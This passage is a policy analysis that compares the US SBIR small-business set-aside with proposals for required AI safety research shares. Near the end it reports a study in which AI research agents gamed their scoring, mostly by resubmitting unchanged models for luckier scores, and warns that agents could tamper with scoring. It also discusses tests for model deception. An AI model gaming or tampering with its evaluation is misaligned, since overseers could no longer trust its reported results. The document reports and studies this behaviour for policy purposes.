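A cap limits how many proposals a company can submit or how many awards it can win, regardless of its performance. Five of the eleven agencies had one in March 2024. Some of these caps applied to each call for proposals, and agencies issue several calls a year. The Department of Energy's limit of ten proposals per call therefore allowed about 20 a year, and the National Science Foundation's limit of one allowed about four.

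NASA, which has caps, and the Navy, which had none, are probably the most useful pair of agencies to compare. Both mostly buy technology for their own use, and both used only conventional topics from 2019 to 2021. Heavy winners took 10 percent of Phase II awards at NASA and 19 percent at the Navy. GAO suggests that the caps may explain NASA's lower share.

Caps may not explain why heavy winners get fewer awards from NASA, since many of these firms specialize in defense and have less to offer the agency. GAO also listed the caps in force in 2024 but counted awards from 2011 to 2020, and a cap that an agency adopted late in that decade would have had little effect on the total.

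A fall in heavy winners' share of awards would not show whether caps raise quality, because a tight enough cap reduces a company's share whether its work is good or bad. A proper test would compare the projects that heavy winners lost because of a cap with the projects that agencies funded instead. No agency seems to have published such a comparison.

### The dispute over a lifetime cap

Senator Ernst's INNOVATE Act would have capped any one company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million. In CSIS's *INNOVATE SBIR*, Phillip Singerman argues for this cap because penalties under the performance standards have not been significant, and many good proposals go unfunded only because the money runs out. He estimates that the cap could have freed $425 million at the Department of Defense, enough for up to 1,700 Phase I awards of $250,000. His paper is much less favorable to companies that win many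 awards than Schwandt and McGinn's study, also from CSIS.

That would leave nothing for Phase II. If half of the new projects later received a Phase II award of $1.1 million, the same money would pay for about 530 projects.

The cap would have excluded almost every heavy winner. In 2022 dollars, 21 of the 22 companies in GAO's study received more than $75 million in SBIR and STTR awards between 2011 and 2020 alone. Because the cap applies to total dollars whether or not anyone uses a company's work, it would probably also have excluded Progeny Systems, which earned more from Phase III contracts than any other company in the Defense program.

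Before the Senate debate, Ernst said that if lawmakers could not agree to her safeguards, "this SBIR set-aside charade should end," Zhang reports. In the debate, she argued that the program favored large companies "who know how to game the system" (Congressional Record, 2026). Senator Markey replied that awards should depend only on the strength of an idea. He said earlier proposals would have automatically excluded more than 50 successful companies in 20 states and severely restricted hundreds of others.

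Markey's argument depends on reviewers being able to identify the best ideas. If they can, a cap forces them to reject some good projects in favor of worse ones. If experienced companies win partly because they can produce proposals cheaply, a cap may improve the selection. But even if reviewers rank every idea correctly, funding the best ones may not do the most good, because a company with a strong idea may need the award less than a newcomer with a slightly weaker one. Howell's evidence from the Department of Energy suggests that awards do less for companies that have already won many. That supports Ernst's aim of spreading the money more widely, though not necessarily a fixed limit of $75 million.

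The compromise dropped the lifetime cap, along with Ernst's proposals to halve STTR funding, limit how many proposals one researcher could lead, and offer one-time awards of $40,000 to companies new to the program. Of her limits, it kept only a requirement that every agency cap the number of proposals from each company, starting in fiscal 2027.

### How agencies have set their limits

*Public Law 119–83* (2026) lets an agency set its limit per year, per call for proposals or per topic, but the limit must be the same for every company. The agency can waive the limit for urgent topics, but for no more than 5 percent of its topics in a year.

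| Agency | New limit per company | Earlier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Nine new or resubmitted applications a year | None |
| Defense | One proposal per topic | One per open topic; usually none for conventional topics |
| NASA | Two proposals in its spring 2026 Phase I call | Ten per call |

The limit at Health and Human Services is the strictest in form because it covers the whole department for a year, but it has already been loosened. NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026), issued in April, counted renewals, revisions and applications from a company's affiliates toward the limit. In July, NIH replaced it with a version that counts only new and resubmitted applications and doesn't mention affiliates. The limit is unlikely to affect many heavy winners, who received only 2 percent of the department's Phase II awards in GAO's study.

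Heavy winners get most of their awards from the Department of Defense, where the new limit is weakest. From October 2026, the department will accept only one proposal per company on each topic, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*, a guide for small defense businesses. It already had that rule for open topics, so the change affects only conventional ones. A company can still apply to every topic. The Air Force study's main sample included 328 conventional competitions in three years, so a company could have submitted more than 100 proposals a year to the Air Force alone without breaking the new rule.

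Markey had told the Senate before the vote that the Pentagon had assured him it would set its limit by topic. Companies had lobbied hard against a yearly limit. Erin Neal, the lobbyist for Defense and NASA awardees, told Zhang that one "would be the death of some of these companies," which usually have to submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. But a limit of nine proposals a year would still leave room for a company that submits eight, though not for the biggest winner in GAO's study, which won about 50 Phase I awards a year across all agencies.

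A yearly limit on proposals would at least make companies choose their best ideas and save reviewers from reading the rest. A limit per topic only stops a company from sending several ideas for the same topic, and the agency might sometimes find those several ideas useful.

NASA's proposal limit is harder to judge. The contracting site Sweetspot (2026) lists a maximum of two proposals per company for the spring call, but according to Granted, NASA now publishes topics in installments and the limit resets with each one. With five installments a year, a company could submit ten proposals.

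### Matching funds

A matching requirement makes a company find money elsewhere before it can receive an award. An outside funder's willingness to pay part of the cost is a better sign of commercial promise than a well-written proposal. The Air Force used matching to encourage companies to raise outside money, first in Phase II awards for later open topics and then in the larger STRATFI and TACFI awards, which help companies get from a prototype to a Phase III contract.

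Private investment is a poor measure of a matched award's success, because the company had to raise it to qualify. Suppose a company needs $40 million for a project, and an agency offers $20 million if investors provide the other $20 million. If no investor would have funded the project alone, the award leads to $40 million of new spending, or $2 for each public dollar (an additionality of 2). If investors would have paid the whole $40 million, the award leads to no new spending, and the additionality is zero. The agency records one private dollar for each public dollar in both cases.

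The 2026 law creates a much larger version. Under the U.S. Senate's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, the bill that became the law, agencies with large SBIR programs can make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for projects lasting up to four years. A company must already have won a Phase II award and must match the full breakthrough award with new money obtained because of it. *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares these awards to the Air Force's.

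That last condition is presumably meant to exclude projects that investors would have funded anyway, but it is hard to enforce. An investor who has already decided to put in $20 million can wait to sign until the company wins the award. The law also lets agencies consider whether private investors are neglecting a field, which is closer to a test of additionality than the ordinary Phase II rules are.

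The matching funds can be private or come from another government program. At the Department of Defense, at least 20 percent of the match must come from the department's own funds outside SBIR, which is at least $6 million for a $30 million award. A senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans. These conditions test usefulness to the agency more directly than the performance standards do, because an official has to spend money that could have bought something else.

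The new awards could take almost a sixth of an agency's SBIR money. The law caps them at 0.5 percent of the agency's whole extramural budget, although the Congressional Research Service describes the cap as 0.5 percent of SBIR funds. At the Department of Defense, the legal cap would be roughly $320 million a year, judging by its fiscal 2023 awards, or ten awards of the maximum size.

One such award costs as much as 100 Phase I awards. Howell's results from the Department of Energy suggest that this is a poor use of money, since small early awards did far more per dollar there than larger later ones. But those later awards required no match, and the Department of Energy rarely buys what it funds. A matched award at the Department of Defense could fund a good prototype through the stage when many projects lack a buyer with a budget. It could also pay for technology that the military had already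 decided to buy.

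## Proposals for a required AI safety share, compared with SBIR

A required safety share would reserve money, staff or computing power for a type of work, AI safety research, whereas SBIR reserves money for a type of company. AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out when they are dangerous. For example, researchers train a model to admit its mistakes, study its internal workings to learn why it gave an answer, or test whether it can break into computer networks.

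### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal appeared in the journal Science in May 2024. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that developers can make models more capable by using more computing power but can't solve the safety problems that way.

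Bengio and colleagues call for a safety research share, but they don't list it among the things governments should require, such as incident reports and access for outside auditors. They also don't define an AI research budget. Their list of research areas is broad enough to include reducing bias, so a company could probably count work on a fairer hiring tool towards the one-third share.

A required AI safety share would work much like SBIR for public funders, because they already pay outsiders to do research. AI companies do much of their research themselves, so they could meet the target by paying their own staff.

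The effect of a required share also depends on whether it is measured in money, staff or computing power. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each a year, and spends another $9 billion a year on computing power for research. If 300 of the researchers work on safety and use 2 percent of the computing power, safety has 30 percent of the staff but only 4.8 percent of the money. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a minimum share of staff, and the main recent proposal is about computing power.

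### A quarter of computing power

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, according to Fortune (2026). About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, the most detailed plan so far for a legally required safety share. Under one of its options, each leading US developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research, which makes models more powerful.

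The table compares these minimums with the split that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes for a developer working at full speed.

| Use of computing power | Gan's full-speed division | AI Futures Project's minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 percent | 70 percent |
| Safety research | 5 percent | 25 percent |
| Capability research | 50 percent | 5 percent |
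| Safety as a share of all research | 9 percent | 83 percent |

By this comparison, capability research would lose nine-tenths of its computing power. The AI Futures Project intends a large cut because it wants to slow the development of dangerous systems as well as increase safety work. With SBIR, Congress wanted more research from small companies, and the loss to universities was a side effect.

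As with SBIR, the base matters as much as the percentage. A quarter of all computing power is five-sixths of what the AI Futures Project would leave for research, while a third of research in Gan's full-speed division would be only 18 percent of the total.

Gan mainly asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when the developer finishes that research and can use the freed chips to serve customers. If customers could use all of those chips right away, they would lose a lot from the delay, and Gan finds that they lose less by giving up some computing power now. If they couldn't, capability research should contribute too.

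That result depends on the assumption that half of the computing power goes to capability research. Gan also cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source in both cases.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5 percent rather than 25 percent. It considers 5 percent low enough to do no harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. It also recommends that the government and companies pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

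### Deciding what counts as safety research

An agency can decide whether a company qualifies for SBIR mostly by checking its size and ownership. A regulator enforcing a safety share would have to judge what a piece of research is for, which is much harder.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment, or getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards, has been "very intertwined with general AI progress." One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers can reasonably call this safety work, but it was also key to building the first AI assistants.

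The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, so it would have auditors check whether a company has published the research instead of whether it is about safety. A company that used the required share of its computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would publish all results and code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would see the unedited records.

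The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if safety research must be published, a company may keep its newest code out of the experiments so that competitors can't copy it. The experiments are then less informative about its newest models. The alternative is to let companies keep the research secret and have auditors confirm that it is about safety and estimate how much each company could gain by using the results to improve its models.

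Even with publication, some of the safety research would make models more powerful. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes, without giving evidence, that the 25 percent reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself rather than require a fixed share. For example, the limit could be a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors. A developer could then meet it however worked best, including with safer but more expensive designs. But such estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are easier to verify and would apply equally to every leading developer.

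### OpenAI's voluntary 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work.

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Suppose it had 100,000 chips then and 500,000 two years later. The promised 20 percent would be 20,000 chips, or 4 percent of the later total. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team was never told whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. If it meant 5 percent, the team would get 5,000 chips a year, or 1 percent of the later total.

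Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and company leaders routinely rejected its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

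In a letter that summer, posted by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. Chief executive Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company," as NDTV reported. In the original announcement, OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. It had also expected many teams to contribute, so it could fairly say that the 20 percent was never meant for one team alone. But a company can reach 20 percent much more easily if it counts all of its safety efforts than if it counts only work on aligning superintelligent systems.

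The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal wording of its promise by spending most of the computing power near the end. It doesn't appear to have published how much it has used so far. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no share. The figure of roughly 20 percent in that paper refers to the extra computing power needed to monitor models while they run.

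### What the law requires now

No US law seems to require AI developers to spend a minimum share of any resource on safety research. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes their shared core as a requirement to publish and carry out a safety framework, which is a company's own plan for managing risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could comply with all three laws without employing any safety researchers.

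Federal rules require less. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, a White House order set up a voluntary program in which companies can submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A bill from Senator Warner would require companies to give the government access to their models, but not to fix the problems that testers found.

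Most other federal proposals concern the safety of the model rather than how much research went into it. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A Senate draft from September would give the government a similar power, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Pachocki also wants safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing. Under rules like these, a developer would do as much safety research as it needed to pass.

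### Who does what under each arrangement

The table compares SBIR with a safety share that developers spend in-house, as most of the proposals would allow.

| Role | SBIR | In-house safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compelled | Federal agencies with large outside research budgets | AI developers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through the agency's existing research budget | The developer, and its customers if they get less computing power or wait longer for better models |
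| Who does the work | Small companies that compete for awards | The developer's own staff |
| Who sets the questions | The agency in conventional topics, the company in open ones | The developer, within the legal definition of safety research |
| Who judges the result | Agency staff, and customers or investors in Phase III | The developer; auditors check publication or purpose |
| Who uses it | The agency, larger contractors or private customers | The developer, and others if it publishes |

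The main difference is that SBIR requires public agencies to fund outside companies, which compete for the money, while an in-house safety share would require a private AI developer to fund its own staff. The developer would keep the reserved money and computing power, and would choose the researchers, their projects and what to do with the results.

The auditors would also have a narrower role than an SBIR agency. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, they would check that a company had used enough computing power and published the work. They would not have to judge the quality of the research, which an SBIR agency must do when it chooses between proposals.

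Lawmakers could instead require developers to pay into a fund for outside researchers, which would be closer to SBIR. If the required share were 3 percent of research spending, a developer that spent $10 billion a year on research would pay $300 million. Developers could contribute computing power as well as money. An independent office would invite proposals from universities, nonprofits and small companies, have experts rank them, and fund the best ones until the money ran out. The office could specify the problems it wanted solved, as in SBIR's conventional topics, or let applicants propose their own.

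Existing proposals only partly describe such a fund. The AI Futures Project's proposal would let a developer donate its safety computing power to outside nonprofits, but it doesn't require a competition or specify who would choose the recipients. Gan notes that another economist, Charles Jones, has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

The fund would still differ from SBIR in who makes the decisions. In the corrosion sensor example, the Navy pays for the research, chooses the company and can buy the finished sensor. A developer would pay into the fund, but the independent office would choose the projects, and the developer would be free to ignore the results. Some researchers would also need access to models that only developers have, so the law would have to say whether developers must provide it. Lawmakers could copy SBIR more closely by making each developer run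 its own competition for outside researchers, but nobody seems to have proposed that.

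## What SBIR predicts for required safety research, premise by premise

The optimistic case for a required safety share rests on six premises:

1. The required share produces real safety research and not other work under a new label.
2. Enough good projects exist to use the money or computing power.
3. The research adds to what developers would have done anyway.
4. The people who set the questions can find useful ones.
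5. Funding does not drift towards people whose main skill is passing review.
6. Someone can recognize success.

A partly true premise reduces the benefit without eliminating it, but these reductions compound across premises. If each premise holds 80 percent of the way, only about a quarter of the hoped-for benefit is left.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between SBIR and a required safety share. The closest is a remark in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper describes a future in which AI systems do most alignment research and the human role is "analogous to a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant."

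### Real research or relabeled work

SBIR agencies as a group spent within 1 percent of what they calculated they owed, but the calculation was open to dispute, and at NASA $118 million depended on it. People who have to meet a percentage usually meet it, and the dispute is then over what counts toward it. The evidence for this is fairly strong because it comes from audits and accounts, although these rarely show whether anyone meant to evade the rule.

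Private investors behave similarly. Most US states give tax credits to "angel" investors, who put their own money into young companies. Howell reports in her NBER summary that the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to create more high-tech companies or jobs. One reason was that insiders and founders' relatives, who would often have invested anyway, could label their stakes as angel investments.

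A safety share would be easier to relabel than either of these, because a developer that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably can plausibly call the work safety research or product development. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would discourage a company from hiding new capability research in its quota. It would do less to stop the company from counting work that it already does and is happy to publish.

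Outside auditors would help if they could show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that may be. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Even unredacted, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

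SBIR therefore suggests that developers would report meeting the minimum, and that part of the reported increase would be work they were already doing. This prediction would fail if the law fixed a definition of safety research and a baseline in advance, and auditors could publish enough for others to check their judgment. There has been some movement towards the second condition. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'.

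### Enough good projects

Bengio and colleagues called for spending a third of research budgets on safety, which is ten times SBIR's 3.2 percent. SBIR offers almost no direct evidence about a share that large. Congress took 34 years to reach 3.2 percent and never raised the rate by more than half a percentage point at a time. Nobody seems to have tested whether the weakest funded projects got worse even as the rate rose to 3.2 percent.

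Advocates of large safety shares don't usually derive them from a count of good projects either. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) chose 25 percent partly because nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge what an industry can afford, but it is little help in judging how much AI safety research is worth doing this year.

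The supply of projects may limit AI safety research less than it limits SBIR, because a developer can move its own staff to safety work instead of waiting for good applicants. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." If they are right, a law that reserved only computing power would not remove the shortage of researchers unless AI systems could do the research.

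AI agents can already do safety research on some problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score based on several public tests. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something better. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

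The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for reducing one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of about six hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

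The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a safety budget could pay for far more attempts than one would expect from the number of human researchers.

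More attempts don't produce proportionally more knowledge. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety at a 5 percent share would come without any dedicated computing power, for example from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

| Safety share of computing power | Learning, compared with a 5 percent share | Gain from the last five points |
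|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.00 | |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 15 percent | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| 20 percent | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 25 percent | 1.62 | 0.12 |

Under this assumption, five times the computing power produces 62 percent more learning. The curve is a guess about how safety research works and isn't based on data, but some decline in returns seems likely.

SBIR's slow growth would suggest phasing in a safety share over many years, but Gan's model favors starting high. Because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, the safety share in his model should be largest, relative to the share for customers, near the start of the most dangerous period. His scenario assumes 18 months between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts. If AI develops that fast, there would be no time for a schedule like SBIR's.

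The remaining prediction is that developers could fill a required share of around 5 percent with good work, but at a quarter or a third, the weakest projects would be much worse than the best, especially if the law took effect quickly. This prediction would be wrong if AI agents became good at safety problems that have no ready-made tests, or if the most valuable safety experiments needed enormous computing power.

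### Research that would not have happened

The best causal evidence on SBIR is about whether awards lead companies to do research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Awards seem to have added research mostly at young companies that were short of money, and to have displaced private spending at some larger, established ones. Leading AI developers look more like the established companies, so on a simple reading, a safety share would add nothing.

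That reading is probably wrong, because a quota is different from a grant. A company can respond to a grant by cutting its own research spending, but a company that must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, and now devotes 4 percent, can't comply without changing something. The agencies' behavior is a better guide than that of the companies they fund, and the agencies mostly stayed close to the minimum.

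How much safety research a minimum adds therefore depends on how much developers already do. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own definition of safety, and other developers may devote a smaller share to it.

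Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 70,000 of them for research. If safety gets 6 percent of those, it has 4,200 chips.

| Legal minimum, as a share of all chips | Chips required | Increase on paper | Increase if the developer relabels up to 8,000 chips of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 800 | None |
| 25 percent | 25,000 | 20,800 | 12,800 |

Developers could easily meet a low minimum percentage with good projects, but they could also meet it by relabeling a little of their existing work. A high minimum would force real change, but developers would be most likely to run out of good projects. The AI Futures Project's plan to start at about 5 percent and raise the minimum later makes sense as a way to test the rules, but it would probably add very little research in the early years.

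A minimum might also add the wrong kind of research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably undersupply exploratory safety research, such as work on entirely different ways of building AI, because the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. A developer free to choose its own projects would have good reason to meet the minimum by improving its current models, since it gets most of the benefit from those improvements.

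SBIR's record, adjusted for the difference between a quota and a grant, suggests that a minimum well above current practice would add research, though less than the full amount required. But even a 25 percent minimum might add little if developers were about to increase their safety work sharply anyway, perhaps because their models had become too dangerous to sell without it.

### Who sets the questions

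In the Air Force study, awards had larger effects when companies proposed their own ideas (open topics) than when the agency specified the technology. The study is well designed, but its evidence on open topics comes from only six competitions. An in-house safety share would resemble an open topic because the developer would choose what to study, and it knows its models better than any regulator does.

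However, a company with an open award had to find someone in the Air Force who might want its product. A developer's safety team would have no outside customer, and it might avoid questions whose answers could delay a release.

Howell's study of 22 universities gives some idea of how private funders shape research. She and four colleagues examined what happened when federal funding in a researcher's field fell and private companies replaced some of it. According to her NBER summary, the cuts doubled a researcher's chance of being named on a patent, nearly halved the chance of founding a high-tech startup, and reduced publications, particularly basic and highly cited ones. Companies tend to want research they can keep for themselves. Requiring developers to publish their safety research would partly counteract this, but it would not make them choose questions that mainly help others.

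Chen and colleagues have some evidence about how specific the questions should be. Their AI agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. People had chosen the ten faults and the tests for measuring them, so the setup resembles the Air Force's broader conventional topics, in which it named a need and left the solution open.

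A regulator would probably get more from naming broad dangers than from prescribing projects, and developers left entirely to themselves would probably favor questions close to their products. If developers would prefer not to find a particular danger, naming it broadly may not be enough, and someone outside the company may have to specify the experiment.

### Skill at passing review

Winning a conventional Air Force award made a company more likely to win further SBIR awards, but there was no sign that it made the company more likely to sell anything else to the military. The evidence for this lock-in is strong because it comes from almost 15,000 proposals. The evidence that companies with many awards produce nothing useful is weaker, and the charge fits perhaps eight of the 25 biggest winners in the Defense program.

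An in-house safety share would involve no competition for awards, so it could not produce mills in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent would be a team that steadily produces publishable papers because auditors count them. The SBIR experience applies more directly to a fund for outside researchers, which would have applicants.

A mill can thrive when proposals are easy to write and reviewers can't tell which ones will succeed. AI makes proposals much easier to write. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in four areas of computer science with the papers human researchers later published in those areas. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success. A fund that judged proposals partly on how well they read would find it hard to tell the two apart.

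AI systems are not yet good at judging safety proposals either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose it 77 percent of the time.

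The human figure overstates how well human reviewers do, because the test leaves out the difficult pairs. Baig and colleagues report that the researchers assessing the proposals agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before any discussion or filtering. These researchers had about 18 minutes to assess three proposals, which is probably too short for a considered opinion, but reviewers with a large pile of applications may not have much longer.

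The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question asked. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. An applicant who noticed this could win by echoing the call for proposals, a skill that experienced SBIR companies also have.

An invented example shows how cheap proposals and weak judging work together. A safety fund receives 200 proposals, of which 20 are good. Then AI makes proposals so cheap that applicants send another 800, all of them weak. The reviewers judge each proposal as good or weak and are right 77 or 60 percent of the time. (These are the accuracies from *TASTE*, although judging one proposal is a different task from choosing between two.)

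| Reviewers' accuracy | Good proposals among those accepted, out of 200 submitted | Good proposals among those accepted, out of 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 77 percent | 27 percent | 6 percent |
| 60 percent | 14 percent | 3 percent |

If the fund can afford 20 projects and picks them at random from the accepted proposals, it will fund about five good projects with the more accurate reviewers, who accept fewer proposals, and fewer than one with the less accurate reviewers. An applicant facing the less accurate reviewers gains little by improving an idea, because they will probably not notice. Sending ten more proposals helps much more, and so does learning what the reviewers like. Critics blame these incentives for SBIR mills. Bowkis and colleagues add that if developers train AI systems on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

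The example assumes that all the extra proposals are weak. If cheap labor produced good and weak proposals in the same proportion as before, the fund would do no worse. The fund could also try some ideas instead of judging them, since an attempt of the kind in Chen and colleagues' study takes only a few dollars and some time on a chip. That would often be wise, because judgments about an idea often reverse once someone has carried it out, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes from earlier work.

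So a fund for outside safety research would probably come to favor applicants who are good at applying, and cheap AI labor would speed this up. The prediction would fail if the fund limited the number of proposals or paid mostly for projects whose results it could test cheaply.

### Recognizing success

Strong evidence shows that SBIR has trouble measuring its results even when they are physical objects, since companies' reports are missing for more than half of awards and nobody verifies the reports that exist. Stanford Law School's *Legal Origins of the Strategic Funding Increase Program* argues that uncertainty about the program's purpose has also reduced its impact. A safety law could have the same trouble if Congress didn't decide whether it wanted safer products, more published science or slower development.

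Defense technology at least has a buyer that can usually tell whether it got what it asked for, even if that buyer can misjudge its needs or run out of money. The Navy can check whether a corrosion sensor works by scraping off the paint and looking. If the sensor misses corrosion, crews will find out within a few years, and the Navy bears the consequences.

Suppose a safety team develops a test for whether a model is deceiving people. The team can try the test on small models it has trained to deceive, but it can't directly check whether the test missed deception in a much more capable model. The developer is the main user of the result and benefits if the test finds nothing, because it can then release the model. If the test is wrong, much of the harm may fall on other people.

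Bowkis and colleagues explain why research on this kind of problem may not correct itself. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up that belief after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. In alignment, the release of a dangerous model could be what reveals the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that studies by AI agents with the same training may share the same blind spots. If three studies are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case out of a thousand, but if they share a flaw, all three could be wrong in one case out of ten.

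The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues checked the agents' methods with a hidden test and simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. In a separate trial, an AI agent spent about 60 hours working on an early version of an Anthropic model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on the simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

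Some agents still tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a method the study reported. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring. They also point out that an agent has no score to improve when a fault is new or rare and no test for it exists.

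A required share would therefore probably produce visible progress on faults with good tests. For other dangers, it would probably produce a lot of work whose value nobody could establish. This prediction could be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, essays such as *Can we safely automate alignment research* argue that AI researchers could also improve the methods people use to check research. Second, the gap in judgment between models and human researchers might close. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers, partly because Fable 5 was already right 69 percent of the time on pairs written for different questions. *The Tasteful Agent* reports that training on choices whose outcomes were later recorded can improve a model's judgment, but researchers lack those outcomes for the dangers that matter most.

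### Whether one program is enough to predict from

SBIR is more varied than a single American program for small companies might seem, which makes it less risky to generalize from. Eleven agencies run it under different rules, so researchers can compare open topics with conventional ones, or agencies that limit proposals with those that don't. Myers and colleagues draw on four decades of evaluations. Some findings also recur outside SBIR, such as the relabeling of angel investments and the benefits of grants to young European companies.

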